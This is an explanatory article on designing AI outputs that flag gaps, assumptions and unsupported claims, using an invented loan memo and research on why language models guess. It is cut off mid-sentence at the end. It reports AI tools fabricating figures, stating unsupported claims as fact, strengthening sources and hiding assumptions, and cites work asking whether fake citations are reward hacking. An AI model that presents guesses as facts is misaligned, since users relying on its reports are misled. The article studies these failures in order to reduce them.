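# Designing AI outputs to flag missing information and unsupported claims

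## What gets filled in, and why models guess

An AI tool that writes reports, completes forms or produces figures draws on documents that a user supplies, sources that it searches, and what its model learned in training. This material often lacks something the task needs. The tool may then supply a plausible substitute, and nothing on the page distinguishes it from supported content. Designing AI outputs to flag missing information means designing these tools, and the way people check their output, so that a reader can see what was missing, what the tool assumed and which statements are unsupported. A *flag* is any visible mark or statement that shows the reader one of these things. *Gap-filling* is supplying the missing content without a flag.

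Models' guesses have already caused problems in real use. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) lists invented citations in legal filings and an Air Canada chatbot that misled a customer about bereavement fares. Consulting firms have also delivered reports with invented sources.

### The lending memo

In an invented case, a loan officer is considering a loan of 500,000 to Brennock Joinery, a small company that makes staircases. She gives an AI tool the bank's memo template and a file with the company's full accounts for 2024, its accounts for 2025 and a letter from its management. The 2025 accounts contain a balance sheet and a profit-and-loss statement but no cash-flow statement, which would show how much money came in and went out. Profit is a poor substitute, because a company can book a sale months before the customer pays. The template has a line for operating cash flow in 2025,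 because Brennock would repay the loan from that money.

The missing statement is a *gap*, meaning information that the task needs but the AI does not have from its input, its sources or its own knowledge. A second gap has a different origin. One line of the template covers the managing director's earlier companies and whether any of them failed, but the file doesn't include this information and the model never learned it.

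The tool returns a memo with every line complete. The memo lists operating cash flow for 2025 as 412,000, a number that appears in no document and came from no calculation. This is a *fabrication*, a figure, quotation or source with no origin in any material or calculation. The memo also lists "no previous insolvencies" for the director. This may well be true, but it is still an *unsupported claim*, a statement without support in the material it should be based on.

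The other faults can occur even when no information is missing. The memo puts bank debt at the end of 2025 at 640,000, but that is the 2024 figure; the 2025 balance sheet shows 810,000. This is *misattribution*, attaching a real figure or source to the wrong thing. According to the management letter, most customers pay within 60 days, but the memo drops the "most". This is *strengthening*, restating a source as firmer than it is. Finally, the memo puts a euro sign on every amount, although the accounts name no currency and Brennock sells in both Ireland and Britain. This is an *unstated assumption*, something the tool treats as true in order to proceed but does not disclose to the user.

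A patient reader can find the wrong debt figure and the missing "most" by checking the file. The 412,000 is harder to catch because the file contains nothing to compare it with.

Research papers call most of this *hallucination*, a term that is rather coarse for design work. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), following an earlier survey, separates factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable knowledge about the world, from faithfulness errors, which involve the supplied context or instructions. If Brennock's director does have a clean record, the insolvency line contains no factuality error, but the bank still has no reason to rely on it.

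### Why a plausible figure comes so easily

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, given the text so far, then picks one, adds it and repeats. If the text contains accounts showing revenue of a few million, followed by the words "Operating cash flow, 2025", the likely continuation is a six-figure number, because numbers of about that size follow such words in the training text. 412,000 fits, as do 380,000, 455,000 and, presumably, the true figure. The basic procedure has no separate step that checks whether a cash-flow statement exists. The model can also produce "not provided", but only if its training has made those words likely enough in that spot.

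Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argued that a model which predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result. They reasoned that any model which generates text can also be used to sort valid statements from invalid ones, and that its rate of false output is at least roughly twice its rate of sorting mistakes. It will make many such mistakes where the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from its first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models rarely miss the capitals of countries, which appear often in the training data. They should be at least as error-prone on the business history of a joinery director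 as on birthdays.

The file plainly shows that the cash-flow statement is missing, and noticing this requires no rare fact. Something else must explain why a model completes the line anyway, and Kalai and colleagues look for that explanation in the later stages of training.

### What a wrong answer costs

After training a model to predict text, developers put it through *post-training*, partly to remove exactly these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors survive because of how models are scored. Most standard tests, or benchmarks, give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a score. Developers consider those scores when they choose data, methods and models. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student who leaves no exam question blank.

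The arithmetic is short. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one costs *k* points, and *withholding* (declining to answer because the support is missing, which research papers call abstention) scores 0. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect this from answering:

*p* − (1 − *p*)*k*

The result is above zero only when *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 0 the threshold is 0, with *k* = 1 it is one half, and with *k* = 3 it is three quarters. (Kalai and colleagues printed a penalty of 2 beside the 75% threshold in 2025; their own formula gives 3.)

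A correct number scores one point, a wrong one loses *k* points, and a blank scores zero. If the model has a 60% chance of getting close enough to Brennock's true cash flow to count as correct, which is a generous estimate, writing a number scores 0.6 points on average at *k* = 0. At *k* = 1 it scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, still better than a blank. At *k* = 3 it scores 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model should leave the line blank. A bank about to lend half a million would presumably set *k* above 3.

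Under accuracy-only grading, where *k* = 0, guessing beats leaving a blank however small *p* is, since even a 1% chance of being right is worth 0.01 points on average and a blank is worth none. As long as the grader would accept some answer, at least one candidate has a positive chance of being right, so there is always a guess worth making. Kalai and colleagues call their proof of this trivial, but the result matters because so many tests are graded this way. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an admission of ignorance might earn 3 or 4, and a fair answer with invented facts in it 5 or 6.

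*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, adds measurements. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the remaining 63.2%. o4-mini was more accurate, but if a correct answer earns a point and an error loses one, it scores −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. The researchers then added an instruction that only correct answers earned credit, so the model should give its best guess. GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8% right, ahead of o4-mini at 20.2%, and its errors rose to 76.7%. Its lower accuracy had come from declining to answer. Both models are now old, and models vary widely in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues,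 2025) reports that when one model lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one 26% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. In February 2026 they tried this on four leading models, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. With one exception, the models withheld more answers as the stated threshold rose, but they still guessed far too often. When given only the instruction, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than answering nothing.

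Besides benchmarks, human ratings may encourage models to guess. *Post-training* often uses these ratings, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters tend to prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. The scoring argument also does little to explain Brennock's euro signs, because Kalai and colleagues exclude errors that depend on context outside the prompt and the response, such as when someone asks about phones but means land lines. Unstated assumptions are largely errors of that kind.

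### Is the scoring really to blame?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the view that models guess because they are rewarded for it. They argue that a transformer, the design behind most of today's large language models, must always produce a next token and has no internal mechanism for withholding an answer. Its confidence values reflect how common a pattern is in text, not knowledge. On their account, guessing is all the model can do, and rewards change only the style. They propose a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain when the claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers.

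Models can generate "I don't know" as they can any other answer, and GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of SimpleQA. The evidence runs against Ackermann and Emanuilov's view that such refusals are just another learned pattern, with nothing inside the model to determine when a refusal is warranted. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that the confidence of Google's Gemma 3 27B tracked its error rate closely (a correlation of −0.97 across 14 bands of confidence). Without any instruction about a threshold, the model became more likely to withhold an answer than to give one once its confidence fell below about 39%. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude that produces "I don't know" by default and switches off when the model recognises a familiar name. On that account, some hallucinations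 occur when the circuit switches off even though the model doesn't know the answer.

Rewards also seem to affect more than style. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models. But *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that training with one fixed penalty builds in one confidence threshold, so uses where errors do more or less harm generally require retraining or choosing another model.

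A broader form of the objection appeals to a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) concludes that, if the proof is right, the practical goal is to manage and disclose hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program with a fixed list of questions and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be nearly useless, so the example addresses the logical claim but does less to show how to build a useful model that doesn't hallucinate. Ackermann and Emanuilov's practical advice holds up better than their theory, because a few lines of ordinary code can establish that Brennock's file has no cash-flow statement, whatever the model's training rewarded.

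Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer another explanation, for a different set of errors. They argue that models often have the relevant fact but follow a more familiar association instead. For example, when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. In a larger test, they wrote biographies that fitted two similar scientists, then added one decisive fact that ruled one of them out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, and many errors persisted even where the model got the decisive fact right when asked about it alone. Brennock's debt figure could be an error of this kind, since the correct figure of 810,000 was in the file. Penalising guesses would probably do little to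 prevent such errors, because a model following the wrong association may be quite confident.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, November 2026) is the most direct test of the incentive idea on fabrication. Naboulsi put 900 questions on case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly downloadable models, from before and after post-training. Citation fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. Asking for citations raised it sharply in the post-trained versions but not in the original ones, a difference of 47.8 points, and the request had an effect even after controlling for answer length. Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would concentrate where fabrication was most tempting, but it did not. On whether reward is the cause, he concludes "possibly, but not proven", because plain instruction-following could produce the same numbers. The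 models were also much smaller than frontier models.

Instruction-following is a plausible cause of guessing. *H-Neurons* (2025) links neurons associated with hallucination to over-compliance, such as accepting a false premise, and traces them back to the first stage of training. This seems slightly at odds with Naboulsi's low rate before post-training, but both findings could hold if early training creates the disposition and post-training brings it out.

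A designer at the bank cannot change how OpenAI or Google trains a model, but does control the request. A template that requires every line to be filled in works like a test with *k* = 0, because a blank counts as failure and an invented number is accepted. Asking a model that has no sources to cite one for everything may make the problem worse.

To change this, the designer first decides, for each kind of gap, whether the tool should ask the user, state an assumption, leave a blank or stop. The designer then chooses the model and its instructions, and creates a form whose fields can stay empty. The tool has to link each claim to its source documents and each calculation to its inputs, and the screen has to show any remaining gaps and doubts. A person then checks the draft, which helps only if people catch a reasonable share of the errors. Finally, someone tests whether the flags work.

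## When to ask, state an assumption, leave a blank or stop

Every lending memo needs roughly the same information, so the bank's designer can make most of these decisions before anyone opens Brennock's file. The designer goes through the template and lists what each line needs, including things people rarely write down, such as the currency of the accounts or whether "bank debt" includes an overdraft. For each item, the designer tries the highest and lowest plausible values to see whether the recommendation would change. Suppose repayments on the new loan and Brennock's existing debt would total 190,000 a year. Brennock could not cover them with an operating cash flow of 150,000 but could easily do so with 400,000. Both figures are plausible, so the bank can't decide without knowing the operating cash flow.

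| Input | In Brennock's file? | Could it change the recommendation? | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank debt, end of 2025 | Yes, 810,000 | Yes | Uses the figure |
| Operating cash flow, 2025 | No | Yes, if it is below about 190,000 | Asks for the statement and leaves a marked blank until it arrives |
| Director's earlier companies | No | Yes, if one of them failed | Leaves a marked blank |
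| Currency of the accounts | No | Yes, if the loan is in another currency | Asks |
| Whether "bank debt" includes the overdraft | No, and the template doesn't define it | Hardly | States an assumption |

Asking makes sense when the user can probably supply the missing information. The loan officer may well know which currency Brennock reports in, or can find out with one phone call. Stating an assumption is better when one reading is much more likely than the others and a wrong choice would do little harm.

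The tool should leave a marked blank when nobody present can supply a missing fact and the rest of the work is useful without it. The blank should include what is missing and where it might come from, for example "2025 cash-flow statement not in file; request from Brennock's accountant". Many forms don't allow such an entry, which is a problem with their design. The tool should stop when a gap undermines everything else. If the 2025 accounts carried a different company number from the loan application, the tool might be describing another business, and a finished memo with a warning would be worse than no memo.

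One document can combine these responses. For Brennock, the tool can complete most of the memo, leave cash flow blank and stop before making a recommendation. It should not write "assumed operating cash flow: 412,000", which is a fabrication even when labelled as an assumption. The tool could work out a rough figure from the profit and the changes between the 2024 and 2025 balance sheets, and show it with its working beside the blank, but the line itself is for a reported figure.

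### What an interruption is worth

A simple rule helps to decide when to ask. Let *p* be the chance that the tool's assumption is wrong, *L* the loss if nobody notices, and *c* the cost of interrupting the user. Asking beats a silent assumption when

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the accounts are not in euros. If the tool wrongly assumes that they are and nobody notices, the credit committee sends the memo back and staff spend 500 minutes redoing it. The silent assumption therefore wastes 0.2 × 500 = 100 minutes on average, while answering a question takes the loan officer 5 minutes, so the tool should ask. These numbers are guesses, but rough guesses are enough, because asking saves time on average whenever the chance of error is above 1%.

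Stating the assumption lowers the expected loss, since the reader may spot the mistake. If she catches a share *s* of wrong assumptions, each costing *r* to fix, and reading the statement costs *a*, the expected cost is

*a* + *p* × [(1 − *s*) × *L* + *s* × *r*]

Suppose the loan officer catches 60% of wrong assumptions, a fix takes 20 minutes and reading the line takes half a minute. For the currency, the expected time is then 0.5 + 0.2 × (0.4 × 500 + 0.6 × 20) = 42.9 minutes. That is less than half the expected time lost by staying silent, but a 5-minute question still takes much less.

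The order changes for the overdraft. The tool's reading of "bank debt" has perhaps a 5% chance of being wrong, an unnoticed error would lose an hour, and a fix would take 5 minutes. The average time lost is 3 minutes with silence, 5 minutes with a question, and 0.5 + 0.05 × (0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 5) = 1.85 minutes with a stated assumption, so stating the assumption is best.

A wrong cash flow figure would mainly lose the bank money. Even if an invented figure had a 60% chance of being close enough, and a wrong one cost the bank only 20,000 on average, filling in the line without flagging it would have an expected cost of 8,000. Requesting the statement takes an email and some days of waiting.

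The rule assumes that the user can answer. If she can answer only half the time, the benefit of asking halves, and she may not know the answer to a question about the director's earlier companies. The time lost to an interruption also depends on when it comes. A tool that works overnight and halts at 2 a.m. loses the rest of the night, which is far more than the 42.9 minutes for stating the currency assumption. It should ask at the start, when someone is there, and otherwise state the assumption and carry on.

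People who delegate long tasks seem to want those early questions. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 16 professionals write instructions for the same kind of project twice, once for a colleague and once for an AI system. The professionals gave the AI rigid, exhaustive instructions because they expected it to start work without understanding what they wanted. They would have preferred a system that clarified their intent first.

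### Models seldom ask on their own

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested three research agents, tools that search in many steps and then write a long report. They first examined questions that three junior researchers had asked such an agent and then rephrased after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 cases, the final question contained something that the first one lacked. Of the first attempts, 45% lacked details of scope, such as the period or population, and 37% lacked the right technical term. They then removed such details from the questions in three benchmarks and had a model grade each report against the complete question.

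When every such detail was removed, GPT-5.4 with search tools asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The two smaller agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, asked in 2% of cases or fewer. In 48% to 93% of cases, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. On one benchmark, scores fell by 60% to 65%.

But the agents' citations were about as accurate as before. One question concerned a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the question didn't mention the surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Checking the citations would not reveal this kind of failure, because the sources can support every claim in a report that answers the wrong question. The Brennock memo could quote its file correctly throughout and still use the wrong definition of debt.

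The agents' instructions didn't warn them that a question might be incomplete. Better instructions might help, but Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompting alone was not enough. Models either asked about every query or asked vague questions that failed to recover the missing information, so the researchers turned to extra training instead. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes the difficulty to training that mainly teaches models to answer questions and does little to teach them to judge when they need to ask one. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which agents tended to invent missing inputs for their tools rather than ask for them.

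The rule of asking only when the information is worth more than the interruption is therefore hard to hand over to the model. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with details removed, concludes that current agents have no robust way of following it. Some newer tests measure both asking too much and failing to ask when needed. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) mentions one, HiL-Bench, that penalises agents for both.

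For a repeated task like the memo, the designer can avoid much of the problem by having ordinary software check the file against the list of inputs. If an input is missing, the software triggers a question, and the model only has to word it. Open-ended requests have no such list, so the designer must rely on the model's judgement, which on this evidence is rather poor.

### Questions can make readers less careful

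Asking also has a drawback that the rule leaves out. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person worked through three decisions with a list of requirements on the screen, and two of the assistant's three answers each broke one requirement. In one scenario, the requirements allowed one week for delivery. The assistant could recommend a lock that met the person's wish to install it without help but would take two weeks to arrive.

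People who had answered the assistant's questions accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% among people it had not questioned. They also spent less time reading, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81. They accepted 60% of faulty answers when the fault was in a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. Compared with people who were not questioned, they felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, although their general trust in the assistant was not measurably higher.

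The questions also had benefits. People accepted more of the correct answers (76%, against 61% without questions) and requested fewer changes to suit their preferences. The evidence that they overlooked more errors is weaker than the evidence that they accepted more faulty answers. They named the fault in 30% of faulty answers, against 38% without questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

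Zheng and colleagues suggest two explanations. Answering a question may make the topic feel settled, or people may relax when they see their own choice reflected in the response. The experiment cannot distinguish between these, but either could affect how the loan officer reads the memo. The officer may check the amounts less carefully after confirming that the accounts are in euros.

As a rough calculation, suppose the memo has a 30% chance of containing some other error that would add 500 minutes of work, and that questions raise the chance of missing it by 13 percentage points, as in the experiment. This adds 0.13 × 0.3 × 500 = 19.5 minutes on average. Asking about the currency now takes 24.5 minutes rather than 5, which is still better than 42.9 for a stated assumption, but a question that would save only 10 minutes is no longer worth asking. The 13 points are only a starting guess, because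 a credit officer who checks memos for a living may behave differently from someone choosing a lock in an online study.

Zheng and colleagues recommend running extra automatic checks on the parts of an answer that the user's replies shaped. They also suggest showing which requirements the system has checked and which conclusions depend on assumptions. They warn that simply marking a topic as "covered" could strengthen the impression that nobody needs to look at it again.

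### The case for guessing

Many omissions do no harm, and a tool that asks about all of them is tiresome. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, removing "moderate-to-severe" from a question about a drug for eczema left the score at a perfect 1.0. In another, the answer scored 0.59 with the original question and 0.84 with a version that used vaguer chemical terms. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of programming tasks, concludes that excess questions can take up the user's effort without improving the result, because the irrelevant answers offset whatever the model learns.

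Users also complain about friction. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced unnecessary dead ends and caveats in response to user feedback. A draft can also reveal things a question cannot, because people often find out what they want by seeing something they don't want. For this reason, Petridis and colleagues propose that AI systems produce rough drafts early in a long task.

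These arguments are good reasons to guess what a user means. If the tool writes a two-page memo and the loan officer wanted one page, she sees the mistake at once and can correct it in a sentence. The arguments are much weaker for guessing facts, because nothing in the memo would show her that a cash flow figure was invented.

### What the developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's rules for how its models should behave on 29 October 2026. The rules are organised around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of these, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about. A new subsection covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out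 what a person intends. A model that does this well should need to ask fewer questions, but it will also make more assumptions, which the user won't see unless the model states them.

The February 2025 version was more direct. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among its guidelines, along with "Express uncertainty". Guidelines have the lowest authority in OpenAI's system, so a developer such as the bank can override them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the October revision similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice.

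Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge when relevant. The constitution treats waiting for a person during long tasks as a real drawback, and encourages Claude to find ways to ask without halting or to make choices that people can see and reverse. It says a pause is most worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models puts more emphasis on stopping. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

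OpenAI and Anthropic both favour candour about uncertainty, and Anthropic's reasoning about pauses is close to the cost rule. But "when appropriate" doesn't specify how likely and how costly an error must be before the tool interrupts a loan officer, so the bank has to set that threshold itself.

### Writing the assumptions list

When the tool does proceed on assumptions, it should list them where the reader can check them. Many such lists are useless:

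- The figures supplied are accurate and complete.
- Market conditions remain broadly stable.
- Some figures are estimates.

The loan officer cannot act on any of this. The last item is the worst, because it admits that the tool filled gaps without revealing which lines it filled. A useful list names each assumption, gives the reason for it and states what would change if it were false. Here is one for a day when the loan officer was away and could not answer the currency question:

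| Assumption | Reason | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| All amounts are in euros | The accounts name no currency; the management letter has a Dublin address | Every amount needs converting before anyone compares it with the loan |
| The 2025 accounts are final | Nothing marks them as a draft, but they carry no signature | Profit and debt may both change, so the memo should wait for signed accounts |
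| "Bank debt" includes the overdraft | The template doesn't define the term | The debt line falls from 810,000 to 730,000; nothing else changes |

The assumption that could do the most damage comes first on the list. The missing cash flow is not on the list because the tool left that line blank instead of assuming a figure. If the loan officer had confirmed the currency, it would go in a separate note of what she had confirmed, so that she could tell her answers from the tool's guesses.

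Some evidence counts against relying on such lists. In three of the four conditions that Wen and colleagues compared, reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than reports whose agents had detected nothing. The researchers suggest that the agents may have detected only the harder cases, where any guess was likely to be poor. The test also had no user who could read an assumption and correct it, so *s*, the share of wrong assumptions caught, was zero. The test shows that stating a guess doesn't improve it, but it didn't measure how much the statement helps a reader.

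That depends on whether readers look for the assumptions in an AI's plan, and getting them to look is a separate problem. In the earlier calculation, the loan officer caught 60% of wrong assumptions. If she catches only 20%, stating the currency assumption loses an average of 81.3 minutes, not much better than the 100 minutes lost by leaving it unstated.

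## Choosing and instructing a model that withholds

The bank has decided that the tool should leave Brennock's cash-flow line blank until the statement arrives. Whether a model does so depends on which model the bank picks and how the bank instructs it. The instruction seems to matter more, at least when the missing information should have been in a document.

### Why two different models can lead

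Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests what models know without looking anything up, with questions on business, law, health, software and other subjects. It gives three figures for each model:

- Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Declining to answer costs nothing.
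- The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct, which includes partial answers and refusals to answer.

In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The 12-point difference means it got about 12% of the questions wrong. It gave no correct answer to 21% of them, so its hallucination rate was about 12/21, or 57%, give or take a few points for rounding. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

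If *A* is a model's accuracy and *H* its hallucination rate, both as fractions, the net score is

100 × [*A* − *H* × (1 − *A*)]

Fable 5.2 gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right, but there are few of those, whereas Carbon almost never gives a wrong answer but gets fewer questions right. Fable 5.2 took the top three net scores at various settings, the lowest of which was 64. Carbon therefore scored at most 64, which by the formula means its accuracy is at most about 65%. A model can have a low hallucination rate even if it can answer very few questions correctly. A tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%, and a program that declined every question would score 0%.

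The net score sets the penalty for a wrong answer, *k* in the earlier arithmetic, at 1. The bank's penalty is higher. Suppose that Carbon's accuracy is 60%, which is a guess. At a hallucination rate of 4%, it would get 1.6% of the questions wrong, and the scores would compare like this:

| Penalty *k* | Fable 5.2 (79% right, 12% wrong) | Model like Carbon (60% right, 1.6% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 60 |
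| 1 | 67 | 58.4 |
| 3 | 43 | 55.2 |
| 9 | −29 | 45.6 |

The cautious model starts to score higher at a penalty just below 2. The designer can make the same calculation for any two models on the list once the bank has some idea of what an error costs.

These figures are most relevant to the memo's line on the managing director's earlier companies, which a model might try to fill in from memory. They are less relevant to the cash-flow line, where the model has to notice that something is missing from a file it was given.

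### When the attachment is missing

Anthropic uses the term *input hallucination* for inventing or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier messages. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) describes two of the company's tests for it. In one, the prompts request a tool the model doesn't have, and in the other, they refer to missing context. Opus 4.7 scored 89.5% on the first, so it presumably went wrong about one time in ten.

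Newer results are more favourable but harder to use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model from September, describes an automated audit of about 4,100 sessions. An older Claude model probed the model under test and scored its behaviour, and may share some of its blind spots. Mythos 5.1 invented inputs significantly less than earlier Claude models. But Anthropic points out that the scores are mainly good for comparing models, so a bank can't use them to estimate how often the model would describe a cash-flow statement it never received.

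Mythos 5.1 also withheld answers less often than its predecessor when answering factual questions from memory. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. Opus 5, released in July, had changed in much the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports higher accuracy than Opus 4.8, slightly more factual hallucination, and a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 answered confidently while unsure.

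So a model can become more faithful to its documents while also becoming more likely to guess from memory. A bank that chose a model by hallucination rate alone might reject one that handles missing attachments well.

Artificial Analysis's version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, which covers 120 legal tasks, is a public test that comes closer to the memo. Artificial Analysis checks every document an AI agent produces against the task's source files, and gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets all the other criteria. The bank could apply the same rule in its own trial by giving each candidate model some old loan files with one document removed.

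### What a short instruction can do

Whichever model the bank chooses, it should tell the model how to use the file. In a small experiment from November 2026, described in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, short pieces of reference material and three-part questions. The material covered some parts and left out others. One question asked whether a visa applicant has to pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the applicant's family is covered. Each of the five questions had six versions of the material, making 30 cases, and each model answered every case five times.

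Mohammadi designed the incomplete versions to invite unsupported conclusions. For the healthcare question, one version included the facts that applicants pay the surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement as the visa holder, but omitted what that entitlement was. A reader could easily assume that the whole family gets free healthcare.

Brennock's file could easily contain a trap like this. Bank debt rose by 170,000 during 2025, from 640,000 to 810,000. Suppose the balance sheets also show cash in the bank rising by 70,000. A model might conclude that the business generated cash that year, when the extra cash may be borrowed money.

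The grading counted an unsupported statement against the model even if it was true or hedged. Saying nothing about a part that the material didn't cover was as acceptable as saying "I don't know".

At first the models received the material with no guidance on how to use it. Mohammadi then added a short instruction to rely on the supplied material alone and, where it left part of the question open, to admit this and not answer from prior knowledge. The results changed sharply:

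| Fault | Haiku 4.5, without instruction | Haiku 4.5, with | Llama 3.1 8B, without | Llama 3.1 8B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim on a part the material didn't cover | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Unsupported claim added to a part it did cover | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| No answer to a part it did cover | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

The 71% and 90% therefore apply when nobody explains the rules to the models, and most of the gap-filling was avoidable. The instruction made far more difference than the choice between the two models. But this is one person's pilot, with short material on three subjects, and a 60-page loan file might well be harder. Haiku's near-perfect results also suggest that the cases are too easy to separate strong models once they have the instruction.

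This is a much better outcome than Kalai and colleagues got by stating a penalty for wrong answers, probably because Mohammadi's instruction is easier to follow. The model has to check whether the answer is in the text it was given, whereas responding well to a penalty requires it to estimate how reliable its recall is.

### The fault that remains

Once they had the instruction, the models rarely added new facts. Most of the remaining errors were claims stronger than the material supported. Given material stating that many job sites prohibit bots, a model answered with a flat "no". Models also presented a language score that most programmes require as the score needed, and treated consent as compulsory when the material gave it as one example of a lawful basis. A stronger grading model found unsupported additions in 17% and 19% of the covered parts, compared with the 2% and 8% in the table,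 so this fault is probably more common than it first appeared.

If the Brennock memo drops "most" from the line about payment within 60 days, a credit officer will expect all the money from December's sales by the end of February. But the management letter would still be accurate if a large customer took five months to pay.

Mohammadi found that models often strengthened a statement by reducing it to yes or no. A template line such as "Customers pay within 60 days: yes/no" encourages this, because neither answer can express "most". The designer could replace it with a line for the payment terms as the source describes them.

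### Checking whether the file is enough

With an instruction alone, the bank relies on the model to detect gaps while it writes. The bank could instead run a separate check beforehand. In 2025, Joren and colleagues proposed giving a language model a question and its supporting text and having it label the text "sufficient" or "insufficient" to answer the question. Text that covers only part of what the question needs counts as insufficient. Checking a whole memo at once is of little use because nearly every loan file lacks something, so the bank would need to run the check separately for each line.

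Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, argue that it works better to ask what is missing. Their method has three steps:

1. A small model reads the question and the text and describes what information is missing. It does this five times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how similar each answer is to the others. It keeps the answer with the highest average similarity. If no answer is similar enough to the rest, the software can treat the text as insufficient.
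3. A larger model looks for the supposedly missing information in the text. If it finds the information, the verdict is "sufficient", and if not, "insufficient".

For the second step, if *v*₁ to *v*₅ are the lists of numbers, answer *i* gets the score

*s*ᵢ = ¼ × Σ cos(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ), summed over the other four answers *j*

where the cosine is close to 1 when two answers mean nearly the same thing. Suppose that four of the five answers for Brennock mention the 2025 cash-flow statement in different words, and one complains that the file gives no figure for bank debt. The four resemble one another, so one of them wins. The larger model searches the file, finds no such statement, and returns "insufficient". The stray complaint about debt drops out.

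If the complaint about debt had been selected, the larger model would have found the 810,000 and marked the file as sufficient, and nobody would have learned about the cash flow. This is another reason to check one line at a time.

The judgment is repeated because a single run is unreliable. In one of Jain and Garimella's examples, a text states that Metallica's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to a tour, and the question is how much the band earned from the tour. One run returned "sufficient", while another returned the objection that total earnings need not all come from touring. The benchmark's official answer is "sufficient", although the objection is arguably reasonable. Disagreement between runs rose sharply from one run to two and levelled off after four.

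The method's advantage over asking directly depends on the kind of question:

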